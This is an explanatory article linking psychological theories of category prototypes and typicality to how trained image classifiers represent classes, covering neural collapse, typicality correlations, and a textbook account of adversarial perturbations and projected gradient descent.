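# How learned classifiers form category prototypes, and how adversarial inputs exploit them

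## Prototypes, typicality and adversarial perturbations: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, using thousands or millions of labelled examples. The network is never given a definition of a cat. Researchers have borrowed ideas from the psychology of human categories to describe how a trained network separates its classes. The most important is the prototype, a central or best representative of a category.

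Someone can often change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that most viewers would overlook the change, and the classifier may assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation. Prototypes and perturbations are related because a network represents each picture as a point in a space. The division of that space into categories determines both which pictures are central to a category and how far a picture must move before its class changes.

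### Definitions and their difficulties

The oldest account of categories treats them as definitions. *The Classical View* (Smith and Medin, 1981) traces this account back to Aristotle. It holds that a concept consists of features that are singly necessary (every member has each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that has all of them is a member). For example, a square is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. Membership is all or nothing, and every member is an equally good example of the category.

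In 1953 the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the word "game" to argue that ordinary words fit this scheme badly. Solitaire has no second player and ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, so a definition of "game" can't require either. Wittgenstein suggested that the members of such a category share a family resemblance, meaning that each has something in common with some of the others, but few or no features are common to all. Smith and Medin reply that this argument relies on the lack of progress in finding a definition of "game", and that nobody has shown that one cannot exist.

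The psychologist Eleanor Rosch brought measurement to the dispute by studying typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had 209 students in the United States rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten everyday categories, such as fruit, bird and furniture, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The average ratings from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.97 or higher, and for nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of the raters gave the best-rated item the same top score. If people carried only definitions in their heads, the task should have puzzled them and their answers should have scattered.

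Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found that more typical members of a category tend to share more attributes with other members. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 items, twenty from each of six categories. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. They then gave each item a score that rose with the number of fellow members sharing its attributes. These scores correlated with typicality, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. People who think of the best examples when they hear a category's name will therefore find many common features, which may be why definitions seem so plausible.

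Correlations in natural categories cannot show whether the attributes or the sense of what is typical came first. Rosch and Mervis therefore also created artificial categories of letter strings so they could control how many letters the strings shared. Strings that shared more letters with their own category and fewer with the rival one were easier to learn, faster to identify and rated as more typical.

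Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) collects findings on how typicality affects other behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, and children learn the typical members first. English speakers use the phrase "technically a bird" for penguins but not for robins. The chapter also covers the basic level, the middle level of generality that people prefer for naming things (dog, rather than animal or dalmatian).

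A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but hardly anyone doubts that it is one. Low typicality is therefore different from doubtful membership. Rosch's rating scale blurred this difference, because a score of 7 meant that an item fit the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". People's inconsistency is better evidence that membership itself comes in degrees. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, when people were asked questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" more than once, they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

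Defenders of definitions have a possible explanation for this uncertainty too. Smith and Medin note that someone unsure whether a tomato is a fruit may have an incomplete definition, or may have two definitions, a technical one that mentions seeds and a common one based on the tomato's role in meals. Neither possibility explains why people judge robins to be more typical than penguins when both are clearly birds. Explaining that requires adding a separate procedure for recognising members, and the procedure would then account for more of the difference than the definition does.

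Rosch warned against reading too much into the word "prototype". She wrote that *the* prototype of a natural category is "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments about many items, and those judgments do not reveal what the mind stores. The same caution applies to neural networks, where "prototype" might refer to the average position of a class's training examples (the class mean), the direction along which the network measures evidence for a class (the weight vector), one stored example, or an image.

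### Three models of categorisation

Rosch's measurements do not show how people decide which category a new item belongs to. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) compares three families of models that offer an answer. Each model treats an item as a point h in a space whose axes are features, and scores it for each category.

In the prototype model a person compares the item with the category's average, m. Similarity falls off with the squared distance:

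S(h) = exp(−‖h − m‖²)

In the exemplar model there is no average. A person remembers individual members e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and adds up the item's similarity to all of them:

S(h) = Σᵢ exp(−β‖h − eᵢ‖²)

The number β sets how quickly a remembered example's influence falls with distance. The best-known version is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986. *The generalized context model* (2012) illustrates it with a category of birds made up of stored individual birds.

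The linear decision-bound model needs neither an average nor memories. It has a dividing line (in many dimensions, a flat surface), and the score is the item's position along an axis that crosses it:

S(h) = w·h + b

Here w holds the weight of each feature and b shifts the line. The score is zero on the line and grows without limit as an input moves farther into the category's side.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a birdwatcher tells two species apart by bill length alone. The short-billed birds seen so far had bills of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, with a mean of 2. The long-billed birds had bills of 5, 6 and 10 centimetres, with a mean of 7. The birdwatcher then sees three new birds, with bills of 5.5, 7 and 12 centimetres. The table gives their scores as long-billed birds, with β set to 1 and the dividing line halfway between the two means, at 4.5.

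| New bird | Prototype | Exemplar | Linear decision bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 cm | 0.11 | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| 7 cm | 1.00 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| 12 cm | almost 0 | 0.02 | 7.5 |

All three models classify all three birds as the long-billed species, but they differ in which bird they rate as the best example. The prototype model rates the 7-centimetre bird highest because it is exactly at the mean, although no remembered bird had that length. The exemplar model rates the 5.5-centimetre bird highest because it is close to two remembered birds. The decision-bound model rates the 12-centimetre bird highest because it is furthest from the line. Inbar and Golan describe this as a preference for extreme members over central ones.

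There is a complication, and it matters for neural networks. The prototype column records how close each bird is to the long-billed mean. Someone choosing between two species needs a different quantity, namely how much closer the bird is to one mean than to the other. When one expands the squares, the term ‖h‖² cancels:

‖h − m_B‖² − ‖h − m_A‖² = 2(m_A − m_B)·h + ‖m_B‖² − ‖m_A‖²

The right-hand side is a linear score. If A is the long-billed species, it equals 10h − 45, which is ten times the score in the last column. A prototype model therefore has the same straight boundary as a decision-bound model, and its choices are more certain the farther a bird is from that boundary, even when the bird is also farther from both means. The 12-centimetre specimen is unusual for the long-billed species, yet the model classifies it with the greatest certainty.

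Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, use this correspondence to build several prototype models. They note that it is limited because the boundary is straight only if the categories have the same spread around their means, and can curve otherwise.

The evidence on which model describes people best depends on what they are asked to categorize. Laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes have mostly favoured exemplar models, although the margin is sometimes small. In *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, Maddox and Ashby (1993) found that the two kinds of model accounted for their data about equally well when each category had a normal distribution and the best boundary was linear. Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs in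 ten categories, about 51 per image, and took the feature space from neural networks. In that space, simple prototype models predicted people's choices better than exemplar models did.

That result held for features from two networks trained to classify images. With hand-designed features, or features from a network trained without labels, none of the models predicted people well. The two classification networks had already trained on the same ten categories. Such training may gather each category into a compact cluster, which would suit a prototype model. The experiment therefore arguably tests the feature space and the categorisation model together.

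### From pixels to probabilities

Each image in that experiment is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. A network passes this list through many layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layers before it. One of the two networks that Battleday and colleagues used ends with 456 numbers per image, called the image's features. These features are the image's coordinates in a feature space, where images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together.

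The output layer is simple by comparison. For each class i it has a weight vector wᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and it computes a raw score, the logit:

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

This is the linear decision-bound formula again, applied once per class. Whatever the earlier layers do, an ordinary classifier's final step computes a score for each class along a weighted axis, rather than measuring distances to stored averages. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, or logit, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie.

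A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a classifier with these three classes divides all the probability among them even for a picture of a teapot. A class can therefore have a softmax probability of 0.99 because its logit is far above the others, even if the picture is not a good example of that class.

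During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p is near one and rises steeply as p falls.

### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture. Let x be the original image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be a list of changes, one per value. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong, while δ stays within a fixed size limit ε (epsilon):

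‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value. The images within the limit form the "epsilon-ball" around x, which is a cube in this norm. A common choice for small images is ε = 8/255. Each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3 percent of the full range.

How small that is depends on how one measures it. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full allowance, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, almost the same as turning one pixel from black to white. The change is modest by this measure, but it affects every part of the image. The limit stands in for the requirement that people still see the original category. Much of its appeal is that a computer can easily check it, but the formula doesn't measure what people see.

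An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder because the class across the nearest decision boundary may not be the target.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has access to the weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and how strongly. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. If the system returns only its top class, without probabilities, each query yields even less information.

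The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at x or at a random point in the epsilon-ball and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

Here y is the correct class, L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each value's gradient, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π moves any value that has left the epsilon-ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.

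For example, a colour value might be 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, all in units of 1/255. If the attack starts at x and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because the projection cancels each further step. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the value moves back down. Many small steps allow this correction, unlike a single large one, because the attacker recomputes the gradient for the current image at each step. Despite the word "descent", an untargeted attack increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong class and the plus sign with a minus, so that the loss for that class falls. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, runs the same loop during training to produce new perturbed examples.

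PGD is a search that can miss adversarial examples. Running the classifier on the altered image confirms any error PGD finds, but when PGD finds none, a different starting point, more steps or another method might still succeed. The share of images still classified correctly after PGD can therefore overstate a classifier's resistance to the best possible attack within the same limit.

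## Where the prototypes are in an ordinary trained classifier

Any prototypes in an ordinary classifier are a by-product of training, because its output layer does not compare inputs with stored averages. The prototype of a class could be the class mean, the class's weight vector, or the input that gives the class its highest logit.

### Class means, weight vectors and logit-maximising inputs

The class mean, m_c, is the closest counterpart to the average in the psychologists' prototype model, but the classifier never computes it. A researcher has to compute it by running the class's training images through the finished network and averaging their feature vectors.

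The classifier uses the weight vector w_c to compute the logit w_c·h + b_c for class c. This vector need not point towards the examples of that class.

The logit-maximising input for class c is the image x, with every colour value between 0 and 1, for which w_c·h(x) + b_c is largest. A program can search for it by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the logit. This resembles a targeted attack without the epsilon-ball constraint. The resulting picture need not look like a member of the class, because the search may end in a part of feature space far from any training image.

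A class mean and a weight vector can point in different directions. Suppose a network has only two features, furriness and ear shape, and must separate cats from dogs. The mean is (10, 1) for cats and (10, −1) for dogs. Measured from the origin, these means are only about 11 degrees apart, because both animals are furry. The weight vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) separate the classes well, but they point in opposite directions and give furriness no weight. Subtracting the global mean m_G, which is the average of the class means and here equals (10, 0), turns the class means into (0, 1) and (0, −1), the same as the weight vectors. Researchers therefore usually compare weight vectors with the centred class means, m_c − m_G.

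Centring does not always remove the difference. If ear shape varies greatly from cat to cat and a steadier feature separates the classes equally well, the best weight vector relies more on the steadier feature. The vector's direction then depends on the spread of the examples as well as their averages.

The output layer is an exact prototype model if each class c has weights w_c = 2m_c and bias b_c = −‖m_c‖², where m_c is the class mean. The score for each class is then 2m_c·h − ‖m_c‖², which equals ‖h‖² minus the squared distance from h to m_c. Since ‖h‖² is the same for every class, it cancels in the comparison, as in the birdwatcher's choice between two species, and the class with the nearest mean scores highest. Whether an ordinary network has prototypes in this sense depends on whether training brings its weights and features close to this arrangement.

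### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that it often does. They trained 480 networks, using three network designs and seven image datasets with equal numbers of examples per class, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can keep falling in this phase because the probability a network assigns to the correct class can still rise, for example from 0.9 to 0.999. Papyan and colleagues named four changes that happen as the loss falls "neural collapse".

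The spread within each class shrinks. The feature vector h of a training image from class c approaches m_c, and distances between images of the same class become negligible compared with distances between classes.

Meanwhile the class means become evenly spaced. The centred means approach equal lengths, and every pair of them approaches the same angle, whose cosine is −1/(C − 1) for C classes. This value follows from the symmetry. Let u₁, …, u_C be the centred means, scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, so the dot product of u₁ with their sum is also zero. That product consists of u₁·u₁, which is 1, and C − 1 equal cosines:

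0 = 1 + (C − 1) cos θ

Two classes therefore lie in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. It forms an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

Each weight vector w_c approaches a multiple of the centred mean m_c − m_G, with the same multiple for every class. Finally, the classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest. Papyan and colleagues prove that once the spread has vanished and the means are evenly spaced, the best output layer for those features must have both of these properties, so the four observations are not independent pieces of evidence.

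An ordinary set of class means can be mistaken for a collapsed one if only their average cosine is measured. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that the average cosine between centred vectors of equal length is always −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. For example, if four class means are at the corners of a square, each has two neighbours at 90 degrees (cosine 0) and one opposite corner at 180 degrees (cosine −1), so the average is −1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron. Abrahao withdraws some of his earlier claims for this reason. The objection does not undermine the 2020 results, because Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the individual cosines differed from one another and from the predicted value, and both differences shrank during training.

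### Three classes in a plane

With three classes and two features, one can draw the whole arrangement. Put the global mean at the origin and the class means at distance 1 from it:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.866)
- truck: (−0.5, −0.866)

Let each weight vector equal its class mean and each offset be zero. The table gives the logits and squared distances for three inputs.

| Feature vector | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Squared distances to the means (cat, dog, truck) |
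|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 3, 3 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.60, 0.13, −0.73 | 0.41, 1.34, 3.08 |
| (3, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 4, 13, 13 |

In every row, the class with the highest logit also has the nearest mean. The decision boundaries are three rays from the origin, each midway between two neighbouring means, so each class occupies a 120-degree wedge with its mean on the centre line.

Among feature vectors of length 1, the cat logit is highest at the cat mean, so the class mean, the weight vector and the logit-maximising input coincide. Without a limit on length, they agree only in direction. In the table, the input at (3, 0) lies well outside the cat cluster but has a cat logit three times that of the cat mean. A search through pixel space for a higher logit will continue outward as long as it can find pictures with longer feature vectors in that direction.

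### Why training favours this arrangement

The loss function has no terms for means or angles. The usual explanation starts from a simplified model in which training can set each example's feature vector freely, ignoring any limits on what the earlier layers can produce. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, plus weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared lengths of the weight vectors. In the simplified model, the penalty also covers the feature vectors.

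If the weight vectors stay fixed, the trade-off between a lower loss and a shorter feature vector is the same for every example of a class. The sum of the loss and the penalty on feature length is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), with a single lowest point. All the examples of a class therefore have the same best position, and any spread among them increases this sum.

The weight vectors have a best position too. At a minimum, the pull of the loss on w_c must balance the pull of weight decay, which gives:

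λ w_c = average over examples of (t_c − p_c) h

Here λ is the strength of the decay, t_c is 1 for examples of class c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the probability the classifier gives class c. Each weight vector is thus a sum of its own class's features minus a share of the other classes' features. If the classes are equal in size and equally spaced, the subtracted part amounts to exactly the global mean m_G, and w_c points along m_c − m_G.

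Even spacing follows from the shape of the loss. As two classes move apart, the loss falls steeply at first and only slightly once they are far apart. If the classes are evenly spaced, moving one pair farther apart and another closer together therefore raises the average loss. For example, if three classes have feature vectors of length 1 and weight vectors of length 4 pointing in the same directions, their average loss is about 0.005 when they are 120 degrees apart. If two of them are instead 90 degrees apart and the third is 135 degrees from both, the average loss is about 0.014.

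These arguments show that the even arrangement is a good one, but training could still get stuck elsewhere. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) rules this out for the simplified model by proving that the simplex arrangements are its only minima and that every other point where the gradient is zero has a downhill direction.

They also fixed the weight vectors to a simplex in advance and trained only the rest of the network. A standard 18-layer network (ResNet18) was as accurate as before. Reducing the number of features to the number of classes as well cut memory use by more than 20 percent. The unchanged accuracy weakens the claim that weight vectors are learned prototypes, because a cat vector chosen before the network has processed any cats contains no knowledge of cats. That knowledge is in the earlier layers, which map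 pictures of cats to the vector's position. An exact simplex also places the cat mean as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean, so the positions of the means cannot show which categories resemble one another.

The simplified model leaves out much of ordinary training, where weight decay usually acts on the network's weights and does not directly penalize the features. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that the network can then shrink its weight vectors and lengthen its feature vectors by the same factor, which reduces the penalty and leaves every logit unchanged. The loss can therefore approach zero without the angles ever becoming even. To prevent this, they scale all feature and weight vectors to length 1, so that a logit depends only on the angle between an input's feature vector and a class's weight vector, which they call a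 learnable class prototype. Networks trained with two new loss functions based on this idea came within about 5 percent of full collapse on the usual measures and, on four image benchmarks, were more accurate than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

The other weakness is the assumption that features can take any values. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) replaces these free features with the outputs of an actual two-layer network, in the mathematically convenient limit of very large width, and proves that training the network makes the within-class spread vanish. The proof does not cover the even spacing of the class means.

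Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed a version of the simplified model in which several linear layers follow the free features, with no weight decay. With three or more such layers and at least four classes, neural collapse is still a stable outcome but no longer the best one, because a signal passing through many matrices keeps more of its strength if it occupies few dimensions. For ten classes and four layers after the features, their formula implies that a two-dimensional arrangement can produce logits about 20 times as large as the simplex for the same total size of weights. In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement they found places the class means around a circle. Ten classes would then be only 36 degrees from their neighbours, so the network would be worse at telling them apart despite being more confident.

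Real networks seldom end up like this. Garrod and colleagues attribute the difference partly to width. They prove that random starting weights in a wide enough network push early training towards collapse. Their model is linear, so this is only a possible explanation for how deep image classifiers behave.

### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Prototypes are useful for classifying new things, but most of the evidence for collapse concerns the training images, which the network has had hundreds of chances to fit. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread separately for training and test images, using several network designs and five datasets. They divided the average squared distance from an image to its class mean by the average squared distance from the class means to the global mean.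 For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this ratio approached zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. It did not become negligible on the test images of any dataset.

Complete collapse on new images is too much to expect. If every new image landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, a network trained on ten images would already be a perfect classifier. Hui and colleagues also considered a weaker condition, under which each new image lands on one of a few fixed points, possibly the wrong one, but that did not happen either.

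Although new images are scattered around the class means, the network still usually assigns them to whichever mean is nearest. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network and this nearest-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero as training continued. The prototype model is therefore more accurate about how the network decides than about where the images lie. An image close to a class mean may still not belong to that class. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* that small targeted perturbations move images almost exactly to the mean of the wrong class.

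It is less clear that collapse makes a classifier better. In the 2020 experiments, test accuracy rose during the late phase in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only about a third of a percentage point, and two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the largest dataset, became less accurate. Other changes during the same phase could also explain the gains. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects, saved copies at different stages, and retrained each copy to recognise eight specific classes such as cat, horse and truck. The copies with the most collapsed features reached the lowest accuracy. A network that moves every animal to one point loses the information that distinguishes a horse from a cat, and it would also lose the information that distinguishes an ordinary horse from an odd one.

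Real networks do not reach full collapse, even on training images. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that a late layer can only rework the features that earlier layers pass to it. They extended the simplified model with a term that keeps the final features close to those of an earlier layer. In this version, the spread within classes shrinks from one layer to the next but does not reach zero, which matches measurements on practical networks. How much spread remains depends on the difficulty of the dataset, the network design and the training settings.

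### Classes with more than one centre

An average can also mislead if a class consists of several separate groups. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, looked for such groups in two image datasets of 100 classes each. They modeled the features of each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and used a statistical procedure to choose the number of clusters. In ResNets, whose layers add their output to their input, the classes fell into two distinct kinds. Some formed a single diffuse cloud, while others seemed to consist of several compact clusters with gaps between them. On average, examples within the clustered classes were no closer together than examples within the diffuse ones.

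The mean of a divided class may lie in a gap between its clusters, like the 7-centimetre mean of the long-billed birds. A few exemplars, or one prototype per cluster, would describe such a class better. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Jamroż and Kurdziel inferred the separate clusters from the shape of the distribution and considered their cluster counts too fragile to report. They did not find the two kinds of class in a plain convolutional network, so the division seems to depend on the network's design as well as on the images. The division is also compatible with partial neural collapse, because a class can be compact compared with its distance from other classes and still contain clusters.

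### Too many classes, or classes of unequal size

A simplex of C points needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Many image classifiers have more than that. A ResNet50, for example, has 2,048 features, and 1,000 classes need only 999. If a classifier has too few dimensions for its number of classes, the class means cannot all be equally far apart.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, worked out what replaces the simplex when there are d + 2 to 2d classes, where d is the number of dimensions. They fixed all feature and weight vectors at length 1 and considered the limit in which only the worst-separated pair of classes matters. In the best arrangements, no two classes are less than 90 degrees apart. Every training example's feature vector still coincides with the weight vector of its class, so the class mean does too.

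The angles between pairs of classes are no longer all equal. Six classes in four dimensions, for instance, can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, so that each class is 120 degrees from two others and 90 degrees from the remaining three. They can also form a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite points at right angles to it. The tetrahedron arrangement gives the lower loss at low temperatures and the triangles at high ones, where the temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. With more than 2d classes in d dimensions, some pairs must be less than 90 degrees apart, a form of the overlap known as superposition.

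Unequal class sizes distort the arrangement even when there are enough dimensions. A class with few examples contributes few terms to the loss, so separating it well lowers the loss less. Koromilas and colleagues report that their length-1 vectors improved accuracy by up to a relative 8.7 percent on severely unbalanced data, which suggests that part of the harm arises because ordinary training lets vector lengths vary.

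Language models have both difficulties. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so each token in the vocabulary is a class, and some tokens are far more common than others. Abrahao examined 14 models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the feature vectors by the token that came next, then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories by the similarity of their mean vectors. If the models had collapsed, nearly all the variation would have been between tokens. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 percent of the variation was between contexts that preceded the same token; in the other, an abnormal case, it was 69 percent. Differences between the broad categories accounted for only 4 to 12 percent in the 13 models. These proportions did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which counts against the idea that larger models would complete the collapse.

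This spread lets a language model make different predictions in different contexts. "Dog" may follow one sentence in which "cat" would have been almost as likely, and another in which "cat" would make no sense. If both contexts had the same feature vector, the model would have to give them identical probabilities for every next word. Abrahao proves, for categories of two tokens, that the spread of the features must be at least proportional to how much information the context gives about which token comes next. In the models he tested, the spread among token means within a category was larger where the context gave more information. The total variation showed no such relation, so his measurements support this explanation more directly for the differences between tokens than for the much larger variation within each token.

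The categories were also most distinct early in training. In the Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, the share of variation that lay between broad categories peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps. It fell to between 5 and 7 percent by the middle of training, then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout. Every token in such a model still has a weight vector and a class mean that can be computed, but the contexts that lead to a token do not gather around a single point.

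## Whether a classifier's scores measure typicality

A picture's typicality is a matter of how people judge it, so the only way to measure it directly is to ask them. Researchers have estimated it indirectly from the logit or softmax probability that a classifier gives the picture for a class, and from the picture's distance to the class mean.

### Probability, distance and typicality

Softmax probability is about whether a picture belongs to a class, so a network may be right to give "bird" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a penguin, even though people rate penguins as poor examples of birds. Distance to the class mean instead measures how average the picture's features are for the class.

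The earlier example of cats, dogs and trucks in a plane shows how far these numbers can diverge. The cat mean is again at (1, 0), but each weight vector is now four times as long as its class mean. The classifier labels all four pictures in the table as "cat". The last column gives the cosine of the angle between each picture's feature vector and the cat mean. Many studies use this cosine instead of distance.

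| Position of the picture | Feature vector | Cat logit | Cat probability | Distance to cat mean | Cosine with cat mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of the mean | (0.6, 0) | 2.4 | 0.948 | 0.4 | 1 |
| At the mean | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| Beyond the mean | (2, 0) | 8 | 0.99999 | 1 | 1 |
| Beyond the mean, towards dog | (2, 2.5) | 8 | 0.966 | 2.69 | 0.62 |

The cat logit is four times the first coordinate, so it keeps rising along that axis even after a picture has passed the cat mean. The picture at the mean is the most central of the four, yet two others have twice its logit. Those two have the same logit, but one is much closer to the dog class, which lowers its cat probability below that of the picture at the mean. The cosine does not depend on the length of the feature vector, so it is the same for the first three pictures.

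The highest-scoring picture can therefore be extreme rather than central. For example, logit-maximising inputs tend to look unnatural, according to *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018). Still, people do not always prefer the average, and someone's idea of a good banana may be yellower and cleaner than most real bananas. Experiments are needed to determine which of these numbers comes closest to human typicality.

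### Correlations with human ratings

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, tested this with eight familiar ImageNet classes, including bananas, pillows and teapots. They collected 16 new photographs for each class, chosen to be as varied as possible. Thirty people in the United States rated how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). Lake and colleagues compared the average ratings with the logits and probabilities from the image classifiers OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

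Both scores agreed fairly well with people's typicality ratings. Averaged over the eight categories, the rank correlations were 0.65 to 0.69 for the logits and 0.63 to 0.67 for the probabilities. The average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, which is roughly the highest correlation any model could achieve. A classifier with simpler, hand-designed features reached only 0.28, so training a classifier on many pictures does not guarantee this agreement.

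Lake and colleagues also averaged the features of 1,300 training images per class and measured the cosine between each new photograph and this class mean. For OverFeat and AlexNet, the cosine correlated with human ratings at 0.67, the same as the probabilities did. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. It also could not have detected the problem of extreme items, because lengthening a feature vector without changing its direction changes its distance from the class mean but not its cosine.

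The correlations between probabilities and ratings varied widely between categories, from 0.73 to 0.82 for bananas but only 0.07 to 0.38 for teapots. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, but OverFeat did the reverse, possibly because the ImageNet training set contained few bed pillows. OverFeat also scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as spotless yellow bananas, which people rated as more typical. Lake and colleagues suggest that people may compare bananas with an ideal that isn't an average of the bananas they have seen.

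Some of the other mismatches were classification errors. OverFeat labelled a red bathtub a dining table, for example, and so gave it a low bathtub score. Such errors can also make the scores agree with human ratings, because a classifier often fails to recognise odd-looking objects, which people tend to rate as poor examples. The photographs were chosen for maximum variety, so some of the correlation could come from these cases, even if the scores are a poor guide to which of two easily recognised teapots is more typical.

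Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, argue against treating the logit as a typicality score. They examined ImageNet pictures with two other networks and found that pictures with the same logit could differ in how typical they looked, like the two pictures with a logit of 8 in the table. Typicality fell as a picture's distance from a class prototype grew. They defined this distance as

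δ(h) = Σⱼ |wⱼ| · |hⱼ − mⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the weight that the output layer gives to feature j for the class, and mⱼ is the average value of that feature among typical members. A feature that matters more to the classifier contributes more to the distance. These tests were qualitative, so they do not establish how much better the distance is than the logit. The method is also somewhat circular, because its prototype already depends on a classifier score. ImageNet has no typicality ratings, so Pino and colleagues treated a picture as typical if the classifier gave its class a probability of at least 98 percent.

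### Separating the features from the scoring rule

A classifier's poor match with human judgments could come from its features or from the rule that turns them into a score. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, examined the two separately, using the same judgments of small photographs as before. Participants chose a category for each photograph rather than rating its typicality, so the data measure graded membership. If half the participants call a blurry animal a cat and the other half call it a dog, a good model should give each category a probability of one half.

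For each photograph, they computed a similarity Sᵢ to every category i, using either a prototype or an exemplar model, and converted the similarities into choice probabilities:

pᵢ = Sᵢ^γ / Σⱼ Sⱼ^γ

The number γ, fitted to people's choices, determines how strongly the model favours the most similar category. A baseline model used the network's own softmax probabilities in place of the similarities. On photographs that nearly everyone classified the same way, it did about as well as the psychological models. On more ambiguous photographs, the exemplar model and the most flexible prototype model predicted people's choices better than the baseline. That prototype model, which gives each category its own spread along each feature, was also 3 percent more accurate than the baseline at predicting people's second most common choice.

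The features thus contain information about graded membership that the network's probabilities do not fully capture. But Battleday and colleagues relied on human judgments to extract it, fitting the importance of each feature to people's choices. Their results also depended much more on which features they used than on whether they used a prototype or an exemplar model.

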